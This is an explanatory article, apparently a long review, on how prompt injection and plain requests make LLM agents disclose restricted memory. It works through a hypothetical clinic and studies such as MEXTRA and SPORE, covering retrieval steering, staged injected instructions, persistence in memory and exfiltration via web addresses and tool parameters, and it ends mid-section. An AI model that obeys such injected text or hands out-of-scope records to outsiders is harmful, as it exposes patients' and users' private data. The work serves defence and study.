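# Prompt injection and the disclosure of restricted agent memory

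## Agent memory, requesters and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its operator or user. The attack matters more when the model is an agent, meaning that it plans steps and calls tools for someone. Many agents now also have long-term memory, which consists of records stored outside the model that the agent searches in later sessions. Some people may be allowed to know what a record contains while others are not, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can disclose it to someone who isn't allowed to know.

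### A clinic with one assistant

A hypothetical clinic runs a single assistant for a doctor, a pharmacist and a patient's sister, who drives him to his appointments. The assistant's memory holds three records about the patient.

| Record | Doctor | Pharmacist | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment time | may know | may know | may know |
| Medication list | may know | may know | may not |
| Laboratory result | may know | may not | may not |

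The clinic example is invented, but it resembles medical episodes in *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose memory several people share. In those episodes, a family member may hear about appointment logistics but not about lab results, medication details or anyone's clinical interpretation. The episodes average 15 people each, while the clinic example has three.

Everyone in the table is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or agent that can hold permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also counts as principals the organisation that deploys the agent, the agent itself, any sub-agents it starts and the services its tools connect to. An outside booking service that the clinic's assistant calls is therefore a principal, although it isn't in the table. The requester is the principal whose request the agent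 is handling now.

A principal's scope is the set of memory records it may learn. The sister's scope has one member. "Learn" is meant to cover more than reading. If she asks whether the potassium result was high and the assistant says yes, she has learned the result without seeing the record. Software often stores the same permissions with each record instead. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each record *m* a set scope(*m*) of the principals who may have it, so the laboratory result carries {doctor}. Permissions also change over time. In *GateMem*, people change who may know what in ordinary sentences midway through an episode, and those sentences are not flagged to the agent as permission changes.

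An unauthorised conversation is an exchange, with a person or a tool, in which a record is disclosed to a recipient who has no right to it. The sister may discuss the appointment with the assistant, but the conversation becomes unauthorised as soon as the assistant discloses a medication.

### How the agent handles a request

Suppose the pharmacist asks whether the patient still takes a blood thinner. The application around the model first authenticates the pharmacist, using a login or token to establish who is asking. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from authorisation, which is the decision whether that person may have what they requested. A system can authenticate people carefully without ever checking whether they are authorised.

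The agent then turns the question into a search and fetches the *k* most similar records, where *k* is a small number that the developer sets. Adapted slightly from *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), the rule is:

R(q, M) = { m ∈ M : f(q, m) is among the k highest scores }

Here q is the query, M the memory store, m a record and f a function that scores how similar two texts are. Usually f compares embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and is trained so that texts on related subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity, a common choice for f, measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, so a question about blood thinners can retrieve a note that mentions only warfarin. One of the two agents in the 2025 paper answers clinicians' questions from hospital records. It ranked past queries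 by edit distance, a cruder measure that counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, and retrieved the top four. The other, a shopping agent, used cosine similarity and retrieved the top three.

The formula includes a query and a store but no variable for the requester. When the sister asks about "his results", her question is about as close to the laboratory result as the doctor's would be, so f returns about the same score.

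Next, the application places the retrieved records in the context, the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The context also includes the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the recent conversation and the pharmacist's question. The model plans, then produces either a reply or a tool call with parameters. Ordinary software runs any tool the model calls and returns the result to the model as new input.

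Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe this as a loop that repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a cap, commonly 5 to 20 tool calls per request. In the systems they study, a tool's answer becomes the next search query, so whoever writes that answer influences which records the agent fetches next. In many deployed systems (they name ChatGPT Memory, Mem0 and agents built on LangChain), retrieval runs automatically, and the user never sees it as a separate action. During the loop, the agent also adds new records to the store, sometimes after summarising, and later searches can retrieve them.

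Many commercial products avoid the sister's question by giving each user a separate memory store under a unique identifier. The clinic can't fully separate its users' stores, because the assistant's purpose is to let the pharmacist ask about something the doctor recorded.

### Instructions and data in one stream

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the requester, who types instructions meant to override the operator's. For example, the sister might try to make the assistant drop its rule about laboratory results. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply, and the requester is often the victim. For example, the doctor might ask for a summary of the morning's email when one message contains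 instructions for the assistant.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They argued that an application blurs the line between data and instructions when it retrieves outside text and gives it to a model. They also noted, well before most products had memory, that an injection could copy itself into a memory store and survive into later sessions.

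The line blurs because the model processes its context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers use tags to mark which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to give the operator's text more authority than a web page's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far the tags govern what happens inside the model. The paper wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The paper then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation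 wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text outweighed its tags. Larger models may give the tags more weight, but they also process their context as one sequence.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and argues that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions. That is slightly too strong, since the tags evidently leave a trace that a classifier can learn to detect. The practical conclusion is still that the tags are not a security boundary, because an attacker can outweigh them by writing in the right style.

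David C's title disputes NIST's comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The two attacks have a similar cause, as NIST says. But developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database cannot run the data. Nobody has an equivalent for the inside of a language model, and David C thinks there may never be one. He wants designers to limit what a model can do after a successful injection. NIST's list of mitigations also includes building systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output when malicious people can access it.

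Some instructions in outside text are harmless, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. This test works well for recipes but is harder to apply to memory. If the booking service replies that it needs the patient's current medication to confirm the slot, a reasonable person could judge that sending the list serves the task of booking, and a model could classify it the same way.

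The same framework has a separate condition, data isolation, which depends only on whether the permissions allow information to flow from its source to its recipient. In the framework's example, a cooking assistant violates this condition by learning one user's grocery budget and mentioning it to a different user in a later session, even if nobody attacked the assistant. Siu and colleagues add that current benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, so they cannot detect this kind of leak. For restricted memory, data isolation looks like the better test because it can be applied even when people disagree about whether an injection took place.

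### The confused deputy

Security engineers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the administrators let it write files in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

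The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. The problem, according to Hardy, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the person who ran it and the administrators, with no way to indicate which one should apply to a given file. He also points out that the code which wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

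An agent that holds one credential for an entire memory store is in the same position as the compiler. When the sister asks about the blood test, the agent queries the store, and the store checks only the agent's credential, which is valid for everything, so her lack of permission has no effect. Siu and colleagues describe this condition as a permission graph with an edge from the agent to the resource but none from the user to the resource. The sister may only need to ask, without tricking anybody, much as typing a file name was enough at Tymshare.

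Default settings make this easy to build by accident. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call with particular values is permissible before running it. Developers can add such a check themselves. The audit covered tools with side effects, such as refunds, and did not cover memory searches, but memory searches have the same gap. An agent with permission to search memory will search for whatever the model puts in the query, and where retrieval runs automatically there may be no tool call to check.

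Hardy proposed that the compiler stop relying on its general authority. The user would instead supply an unforgeable token that both names the output file and grants the right to write to it. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. Similarly, the clinic could run the sister's search with the sister's permissions, which would deal with her question. This would not protect against the malicious email in the doctor's inbox, because the agent reads that email while working for the doctor, with the doctor's permissions. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for roughly this reason. Engineers could repair the compiler, but the tasks a model is used for require it to keep reading untrusted text.

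### How a restricted record gets out

An agent's memory is also vulnerable to poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters records so that the agent later works from false ones. A forged note that the patient tolerates penicillin could seriously harm him without revealing anything about him. Lin and colleagues class poisoning mainly as a failure of integrity and disclosure as a failure of confidentiality, but say that the classes overlap. For instance, a planted record may contain an instruction to disclose other records.

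Disclosure itself can happen by quite different routes, and a control that closes one of them may do nothing for another. The most obvious is out-of-scope retrieval. The sister asks what the blood test showed, the search ranks the laboratory result at the top, and the agent puts it in the context. From then on only the model's own restraint keeps it from her. MEXTRA, the attack in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, exploits this by asking agents to hand over the past queries they have just retrieved. Lin and colleagues state the condition that rules it out by putting the requester, π, into the retrieval rule:

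R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

The search must return only memories within the requester's scope. A memory gate, which checks what may pass from the store into the context, can enforce this.

Misdirected disclosure can happen even when the retrieval condition is satisfied, because the condition covers the requester but not the recipient. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to arrange a follow-up, and the assistant fetches the medication list, which she is allowed to know. If it then copies the list into the parameters of the booking tool, an outside company receives it. An injected instruction can cause this kind of disclosure. Gao and colleagues built an attack, SPORE, that uses a malicious tool to extract records from a user's own isolated store. They also report that agents routinely put retrieved memory into tool parameters with no attacker involved.

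Lost permissions are harder to spot because every check can appear to pass. After the doctor's session, the assistant writes a note saying that the appointment has moved to Thursday because the patient's potassium came back high. The note combines a record that all three people may see with one that only the doctor may see, so only the doctor should get it. But it reads like an appointment note, and the software may well file it with the appointment's permissions. Lin and colleagues require a separate release check for summaries, covering every record that went into them, because their retrieval condition applies to stored entries before they are combined. Without that check, if the sister asks what time to pick her brother up on Thursday, the search finds the note and the gate releases it to her, even though it has identified her correctly.

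## Requesters who ask for other people's memories

The simplest way to reach a restricted record is to ask for it. The patient's sister has an account at the clinic, so she can question the assistant without a malicious email or a stolen password. Once a search that isn't restricted by who is asking has brought other people's records into the context, she only has to get the model to print them. If an ordinary question isn't enough, she can use direct prompt injection.

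### Extraction from document stores

Researchers first worked this out on retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler kind of system that searches documents in much the same way and gives the results to a model. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split the attacker's request into text that steers the search and an instruction for the model to repeat whatever the search found. They sent 250 such requests, using random web text to steer the search, to a system that held company emails from Enron. The system used GPT-3.5-turbo and fetched two emails per request. The search returned 452 different emails, and 116 of the requests made the model copy out at least 20 tokens word for word. When they aimed their requests at phone numbers and other personal details, they collected 205 of these details.

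Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attributed the weakness to models' tendency to follow instructions. They tested open models from 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The largest models copied text most faithfully, and instruction tuning (training a model to do what it is told) made copying far easier to trigger. The researchers also attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT built around files their creators had uploaded. All 25 leaked file contents within two queries, and 100 queries recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book verbatim.

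Models that are worse at following instructions leak less. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) reports near-zero success for this kind of attack on Gemma-2B-IT, a very small model from Google. This is little help to operators, who presumably choose models that follow instructions well.

### What changes with an agent

An agent's context includes tool descriptions, database layouts and worked examples as well as the retrieved records. When *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* asked its medical agent simply to repeat everything, the agent returned a summary of the operator's notes about database tables and none of the stored questions. The request failed because it was too vague. To work on an agent, a request has to single out the retrieved records and put printing them ahead of the normal task.

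The attack also has to get the records out through a channel the agent uses. Many agents don't reply in prose. The shopping agent in the same paper can only type in a website's search box or click its buttons, so it can't follow an instruction to output text. The attack had to make it type the records into the search box. The medical agent writes and runs code, and its answer is whatever the code returns. A defensive filter that checks only chat replies would miss records leaving through a search box.

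Some agents write their own search queries, which creates a further obstacle for the requester. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on Gemini-3-Flash that look things up through tools. Such an agent may reduce a detailed account of symptoms to the search term "headache", so different requests fetch the same records. Blunt orders to reveal everything did poorly. The strongest older attack adapted for the study recovered 47.0% of 200 records in 200 requests, while a new method built from ordinary-looking questions recovered 74.3%. These attacks targeted a tool's reference data, not anyone's memories. The obstacle is also absent where retrieval runs automatically on the user's own message, as in many memory products.

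### The MEXTRA experiment

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* established the attack on agent memory and named it MEXTRA. Its two agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and each had 200 stored records. Each record paired a past user's question with the agent's solution. The medical questions came from MIMIC-III, a database of real hospital records, and the shopping questions from Webshop, a simulated online store.

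The attacker could see only the agent's output and knew only roughly what the agent was for. The attacker wanted the past questions, because anyone who has a question can get the agent to solve it again. A clinician's question that names a patient and a drug can be revealing enough without its answer. GPT-4 wrote 30 differently worded requests for each agent. The agent's memory did not change during the test, and if the agent did not print everything it had retrieved for a request, that request got up to two more tries.

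| Measure | Medical agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct past questions printed | 50 | 26 |
| Distinct records retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Requests that printed every question they retrieved | 83% | 87% |
| Requests that printed at least one | 83% | 90% |
| Questions printed, as a share of the maximum possible | 42% | 29% |

The two middle percentages are nearly equal, so a request that worked at all usually worked completely.

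The paper then tested the attack with parts removed. Without the instruction about the output channel, the number of questions extracted from the shopping agent fell from 26 to 6. For the medical agent it fell only from 50 to 36, since code that returns text has looser format requirements. GPT-4 also wrote worse requests when it had no examples, and these extracted 29 questions from the medical agent and 8 from the shopping agent. On the shopping agent, these requests retrieved more records than the full attack did (32 against 27), but none got the agent to print everything it had retrieved.

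Changing the agent's model made less difference than one might expect. On the shopping agent, GPT-4 revealed 23 questions and Llama 3 70B revealed 17. Llama's lower figure reflects its difficulty completing tasks, including the attacker's, rather than caution. It completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, against about 40% for the other two models.

### A ceiling on leakage

The search puts only *k* records in front of the model at a time, which limits what a given number of requests can expose. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the sets of records that *n* requests retrieve, Q the set of records the agent prints, and *m* the number of records in the store. If the agent can print only what the search retrieved, then:

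|Q| ≤ |R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ| ≤ min(nk, m)

For the medical agent, 30 requests at 4 records each give a ceiling of 120. The requests retrieved 55 distinct records, so the other 65 places went to repeats. The agent then printed 50 of the 55. The yield is the product of the two steps:

(55 / 120) × (50 / 55) ≈ 0.46 × 0.91 ≈ 0.42

For the shopping agent, the ceiling is 90, and the same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.96 ≈ 0.29. In both cases, the attacker lost far more records to overlap between requests than to any refusals by the model. Thirty random draws of four records from 200 would reach about 91 different records on average, and 30 draws of three would reach about 73. MEXTRA's requests reached far fewer because they were all rewordings of one request.

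This probably explains why the similarity function mattered so much. Under cosine similarity, 30 ways of saying the same thing retrieve the same few records, whereas edit distance distinguishes them by wording and length. In the paper's tests, switching the medical agent from edit distance to cosine similarity reduced the number of leaked questions from 50 to 20. The opposite switch on the shopping agent raised it from 26 to 46. The choice of embedding model had only a slight effect.

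An agent that uses cosine similarity is still vulnerable. An attacker who has worked out which function the agent uses can vary the subject of the requests as well as the wording. With 50 requests to the shopping agent, this raised the number of distinct records retrieved from 35 to 84, out of a possible 150, although the agent failed to print many of them. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found the same weakness in document stores. When they made each new query differ from the earlier ones, all six attacks they tested improved, and one attack's share of non-repeated records rose from 56.9% to 71.8%.

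That benchmark also tested a similarity threshold, which drops any record that matches the query too loosely. With the threshold set at a cosine similarity of 0.5 or higher, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but legitimate retrieval also got much worse. At 0.3, the threshold mainly stopped attacks whose queries looked unnatural, while attacks phrased like real questions largely got through. The sister's question about the blood test would look natural, so it would probably get through too.

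The medical agent leaked more questions from a larger memory, but a smaller share of the total. It leaked 31 from a store of 50 records (62%) and 59 from a store of 500 (12%). One would expect the share to fall when *n* and *k* stay fixed. The MEXTRA paper concludes that larger memories carry more risk, which is right if one counts the records leaked.

Raising *k* from 1 to 5 increased the leakage from both agents. Zeng and colleagues had seen little extra leakage when they raised *k* from 1 to 4 on Llama 2 7B, and suggested that the model couldn't copy out so much text coherently. MEXTRA's shopping agent showed some sign of the same limit, leaving out retrieved questions once *k* reached 4. This limit seems likely to fade as models get better at handling long contexts.

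An operator could try to use the ceiling by keeping *k* small and rationing requests. This would slow down someone who wants the whole store, but MEXTRA's yield was still climbing at 50 requests with no clear slowdown, and an attacker can return another day. Some software also sets very high limits. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, returns 5 records by default but allows 1,000 in one call, and doesn't limit how often an agent searches. A single call at that maximum could return every record in either of MEXTRA's stores.

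The bigger problem is that the ceiling is on the number of records, and the sister wants only one, so *n* = 1 is enough for her. Published success rates can mislead in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues describe a later attack, ADAM, which adapts its requests to the answers it has already received. Its success rate is the fraction of attempts that recover at least one new record, so the rate can be high even when the attack recovers only a small part of the store.

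### Direct questions and jailbreaks

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study published by the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the phrasing of a request matters. They planted random codes, labelled as private, in long chat histories and then tried to retrieve them with three kinds of request. A direct probe asked for the secret, and an indirect probe asked what the agent remembered about the user. A jailbreak, which is a request disguised to get past a model's safety training, posed as a developer's debugging command.

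The study stored each history in three forms: the user's raw messages, a list of key personal facts, and a one-sentence summary of each session. It retrieved 1, 3 or 6 pieces at a time. The table gives the share of codes recovered from 100 histories, averaged over the three retrieval sizes. The result for raw messages comes first, followed by the result for key facts.

| Model | Direct | Indirect | Jailbreak |
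|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 63%, then 28% | 49%, then 28% | 56%, then 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66%, then 30% | 49%, then 30% | 0%, then 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, then 21% | 49%, then 21% | 0%, then 3% |

GPT-4o-mini never disclosed the code in response to the jailbreak, but it did so for two thirds of the plain requests. It would therefore have received a perfect score on a security test made up only of jailbreaks. The model evidently learned from safety training to recognise a suspicious style of request, but it could hardly have learned who was entitled to the code, since nothing in a plain question shows that.

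Retrieving more helped both the attacker and the user. With raw messages and Gemma 3 12B, on the full set of 500 histories, retrieving six pieces instead of one raised recovery of the codes from 47% to about 90%, and the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly from 46% to 66%.

Storing key facts instead of raw messages looks like a much better tradeoff by comparison. It cut recovery by about 60% on both Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o-mini, and reduced useful recall by only four or five percentage points. With one-sentence summaries, GPT-4o-mini revealed just 2% of the codes, but Gemma still revealed 27%.

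This tradeoff probably wouldn't hold for a clinic. Summaries tend to drop random codes, but Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary facts that survive rewording, and Gemma's recall of those barely changed (0.44 with raw messages, 0.43 with summaries). "His potassium came back high" is a fact of that sort. Summaries also create extra copies. In a smaller test on 50 histories, deleting the original message but keeping the key-fact version left about a fifth of the codes recoverable.

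These figures measure how easily agents disclose stored material, not how often they disclose it to the wrong person, which *GateMem* examines. Each history belonged to a single user, and the study included no second person with different rights. A direct question could therefore have come from the owner, in which case answering it was correct.

### Separate stores

Since the attack depends on a shared store, the obvious remedy is to give each user a separate one, as many products already do. Gao and colleagues, who looked at ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0, conclude that this makes extraction by another user "impossible by construction". If a search can return only the requester's own records, even a model that follows every instruction has nobody else's records to print, however the request is worded. The argument doesn't depend on how strong or well trained the model is, so it is much more robust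 than any of the percentages above.

MEXTRA is not a counterexample because, according to its paper, its agents had no separation between users or sessions. The paper also says that adding separation would probably limit the attack. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) cites MEXTRA and SPORE together as evidence that isolating storage is not enough to keep memory confidential. Only SPORE supports that claim, because only SPORE attacked an isolated store. It did so through a malicious tool, a setting in which MEXTRA's method recovered only 3% of records from an agent running on GPT-5-mini.

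Isolating users' memories can also block a lot of useful information. When *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested defences against poisoning on the medical agent that MEXTRA had attacked, isolating users removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. *AIM* (2026) also objects that per-user memory keeps useful common knowledge from other users, and proposes marking each memory as either private to one user or public to all. The clinic's medication list fits neither label, because the doctor and the pharmacist are allowed to know it but the sister is not.

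The claim of impossibility also assumes that the agent can search only the requester's own records, which must be true of every search it makes. Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical database and separates them with a filter on identifiers, so the guarantee depends on the filter working correctly and receiving the right identifier. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an index that mixes identities can let one user's query retrieve another's memories.

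The identifier must also belong to the right principal. *memorywire* limits each search to one agent's records, but states that a caller with that agent's identifier can extract everything the agent stored. At the clinic, where three people share one agent, such a filter would pass every record to the sister, another instance of the confused deputy problem.

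## Injected content that makes a user's own agent send memory out

Suppose the clinic repairs that filter, so that the memory store checks who is asking and returns only records in that person's scope. The sister can no longer get the laboratory result by asking for it, but a stranger with no account at the clinic might still get it by putting text where the doctor's agent will read it. The doctor is honest and is allowed to see everything the agent fetches for her. The disclosure happens afterwards, when the agent sends what it fetched to somebody else.

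This attack works only on an agent that can read text from outsiders, access private data and send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The clinic's assistant has all three abilities, since it reads email, searches patient records and books appointments through an outside company.

### How every memory check can pass

The doctor asks for a summary of the morning's email. One message, apparently from an equipment supplier, contains instructions meant for the assistant.

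| What the agent does | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the request | Is this the doctor? | Pass |
| Reads the supplier's message | May the doctor read this mailbox? | Pass |
| Searches memory, using words from the message | Does the search run with the doctor's permissions? | Pass |
| Puts the laboratory result in the context | Is the doctor in the record's scope? | Pass |
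| Opens a web address that contains the result | May the agent use the browser? | Pass |

The supplier, an outsider, influences the memory search because its wording helps decide which records come back. Lin and colleagues' retrieval condition still holds, because the doctor is allowed to know every record returned. But the condition doesn't cover who wrote the query or who receives the output, so a memory gate that enforces it perfectly will release the laboratory result. The conversation becomes unauthorised only when the agent opens the web address.

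A web address can carry data because a browser sends the whole address to the server it names. Whoever runs that server can read anything the agent added to the end. Some chat applications load the images in a reply automatically, so an image's address can send data without a click. Other agents can send data in an email, a posted message or the parameters of a tool call.

The supplier, as an outsider, has some handicaps compared with the sister. The sister can question the assistant whenever she likes and read its answers. The supplier has to wait until the doctor's agent reads the message, and doesn't know what the memory holds. The SPORE experiments mainly tested whether these handicaps matter much.

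### SPORE and the malicious tool

SPORE, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, attacks agents that already keep each user's memory separate. The attacker is a developer who offers a tool through a public marketplace, and the user's agent calls it like any other tool. The developer can change the server's replies after users connect, so a review at installation could miss the attack. The attacker can't see the model's internals, the operator's prompt or the victim's memory, but can open an ordinary account with the same agent and plant memories there to practise on.

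The attack works badly when each tool reply contains both an instruction to hand over memories and a probe, which is text that steers the search towards a subject. The search uses the whole reply as its query, so the instruction affects the results much more than the probe does.

A simplified model of embeddings shows why. Treat the vector for a reply as the sum of a probe vector and an instruction vector. Let two probes on unrelated subjects be perpendicular and of length 1, and let the instruction be perpendicular to both, with length λ. The cosine similarity between the two complete replies is then:

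λ² / (1 + λ²)

The similarity is 0 with no instruction (λ = 0), so the two searches can return different records, but it rises to 0.8 at λ = 2, and the searches then return much the same records. Real embedding models don't simply add vectors, but Gao and colleagues observed the same effect. Probes about health and finance began to retrieve overlapping records once the same instruction followed both. A similar overlap eliminated most of the potential yield of MEXTRA's thirty rewordings of a single request.

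SPORE sends the instruction once and then sends replies that contain only probes. The search uses only the newest reply, but the model also receives the recent conversation, including the earlier instruction. The model therefore keeps passing records to the tool as the probes change subject. This also leaves most of the hostile tool's replies with no instruction for a defender to detect.

The attacker also has few opportunities to extract memory. A weather tool, for example, is called only when somebody asks about the weather, and the platform limits how many calls can follow. SPORE leaves text in the agent's memory so that the user's later messages, even on different subjects, can restart the extraction.

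### What SPORE extracted

The main experiment used a locally built agent with 200 records from HealthCareMagic, a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors. Each search returned three records. In the first setting, which Gao and colleagues call "trigger-unlimited", the user made 200 requests that invoked the malicious tool. In the second, the user invoked it up to 20 times and also talked about other things in the same session. In the third, the user invoked it once and then asked 200 ordinary questions in new sessions. The table gives the share of the 200 records that reached the attacker.

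| Model | 200 triggers | 20 triggers, session continues | One trigger, later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 47.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 42.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |

On GPT-5-mini with 200 triggers, the best of three older attacks, RAG-Thief, extracted 30.0%. The older attacks sent the instruction and the probe together. When Gao and colleagues changed them to send the two separately, as SPORE does, the attacks did better but stopped improving after about 100 requests, and SPORE ended with nearly twice as many records. SPORE's method of choosing probes, which favours subjects it has not yet covered, therefore seems to matter more than the separation, although the separation makes that method effective.

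One trigger can leak many records, so the figure for 20 triggers does not represent 20 leaks. With one trigger in a continuing session, SPORE extracted 28 records (14.0%) from GPT-5-mini. The attack ran in cycles of five rounds, with three records a round, so one cycle could extract about 15. The agent must have sent the rest while the user was asking about something else. Limiting how often an agent may call an untrusted tool for one request would therefore not limit the total loss, unless the hostile text was also removed from the context.

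In the later-session test, the agent had stored the hostile text in long-term memory, and similar questions retrieved it. Another attack, Trojan Hippo, persists in the same way. The user asked 200 follow-up questions close in subject to the stored text, which helps explain why the 76.5% is so much higher than the 47.0%. When the questions were only loosely related to the text, GPT-5-mini disclosed 42.0%. That is still a lot from a single use of a malicious tool, though few users would ask 200 questions about their plans in a row.

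Extraction also depended on the type of memory. With 200 triggers, extraction from GPT-5-mini fell to 57.5% on everyday conversations from LoCoMo, a dataset for testing long-term memory. On the medical records, using a memory system that filters what it retrieves and summarises what it stores reduced extraction from 80.0% to 55.0%. As with MEXTRA, extraction rose when each search returned more records, from roughly 60% with two to 90.5% with six.

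Victims would sometimes have noticed a problem. With 200 triggers, the GPT-5-mini agent answered 61.5% of the user's requests correctly, and the others generally ended in an error. Most people would stop using a tool that failed more than a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.0% correctly in the same setting and 98.0% in the later-session test, so a problem would be much harder to spot.

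### Dify, Coze and the identity of the victim

Gao and colleagues also attacked agents they set up on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. They used the same test records and no real users' data. The default model in their experiments was GPT-5-mini, but they don't say which model they used for these results.

| Platform | Frequent triggers | Few triggers, session continues | One trigger, later sessions |
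|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | 53.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| Coze | 60.5% | 67.5% | 29.5% |

Three of the six results exceed 50%, although the paper reports that most do. Compared with the local agent, extraction fell most in later sessions, by more than half. Mem0 condenses conversations into short facts before it stores them, which may have damaged the hostile text. Even so, about 60 of 200 medical records left each platform after one use of the tool.

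Stolen medical questions do more harm if the attacker also learns who asked them. Many tools use OAuth, a standard in which an agent presents a token to show that it acts for a particular user. If the malicious tool requires such a token, its developer can read any identity details inside and link each stolen record to a name or account. Gao and colleagues say attackers could use this for profiling and extortion, but they don't measure it. How much a token reveals depends on who issues it. At the clinic, the attacker might not need the token, because a booking company would normally need to know which patient it was booking for.

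### Filters and stricter prompts

Gao and colleagues tried two defences on GPT-5-mini in the setting with 200 triggers. In one, a second language model checked each tool reply for injected instructions. The other, prompt hardening, added rules to the operator's prompt forbidding the agent to transmit private data.

| Attack | No defence | Filtered tool replies | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
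| MEXTRA | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| IKEA | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| SPORE | 80.0% | 54.0% | 32.5% |

The hardened prompt nearly stopped RAG-Thief, but SPORE still extracted 65 records. An operator who tested only against RAG-Thief would have overestimated the prompt's protection. All the attacks in the table used the same instruction, which SPORE's developers had found by automatically searching for wording that gets past a model's safety training. SPORE probably extracted more because only it could steer the memory search well enough to take advantage each time the instruction worked.

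SPORE is also hard to filter because only occasional replies contain an instruction, and a single miss lets the agent continue through several rounds of innocent-looking probes. A filter that judged the sequence of calls, instead of one reply at a time, might do better. The study did not test such a filter, combine the two defences, or measure how much legitimate work either one disrupted.

Gao and colleagues conclude that any defence that relies on natural language remains vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adapting, and they would rather limit each tool to certain records. A test of two simple defences on one small model can't establish anything so general. But the result does show that neither defence should be treated as a security boundary, which is consistent with David C's advice to design for the case where an injection succeeds.

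### Limits of the SPORE study

The percentages were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each victim was a simulated user with 200 records from a research dataset, while a real person's memory might hold thousands of entries, many of them trivial. The user had already connected the malicious tool. The agent automatically searched memory using the tool's reply as the query, and it did not need the user's approval to send what it found. If an agent searched using only the user's words, the attacker could not control the searches, but the agent could still leak whatever was already in its context.

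The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-5-mini was small even when it was new, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of 13 models in a large public test of injection resistance. Current models would probably refuse SPORE's instruction much more often, but it is hard to guess how much more because the attacker can tune the instruction against the same model the victim uses.

The data could probably leak by the same path with a different model. User-level isolation worked as designed in every run, and the agent still sent the records out. A stronger model may follow the hostile instruction less often, but isolation gives no protection when it does.

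### Disclosures in commercial products

Researchers have found the same path in widely used products. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that begins when a user asks for a summary of a web page. Cyber Security News identifies the model as Grok 4.5 Fast.

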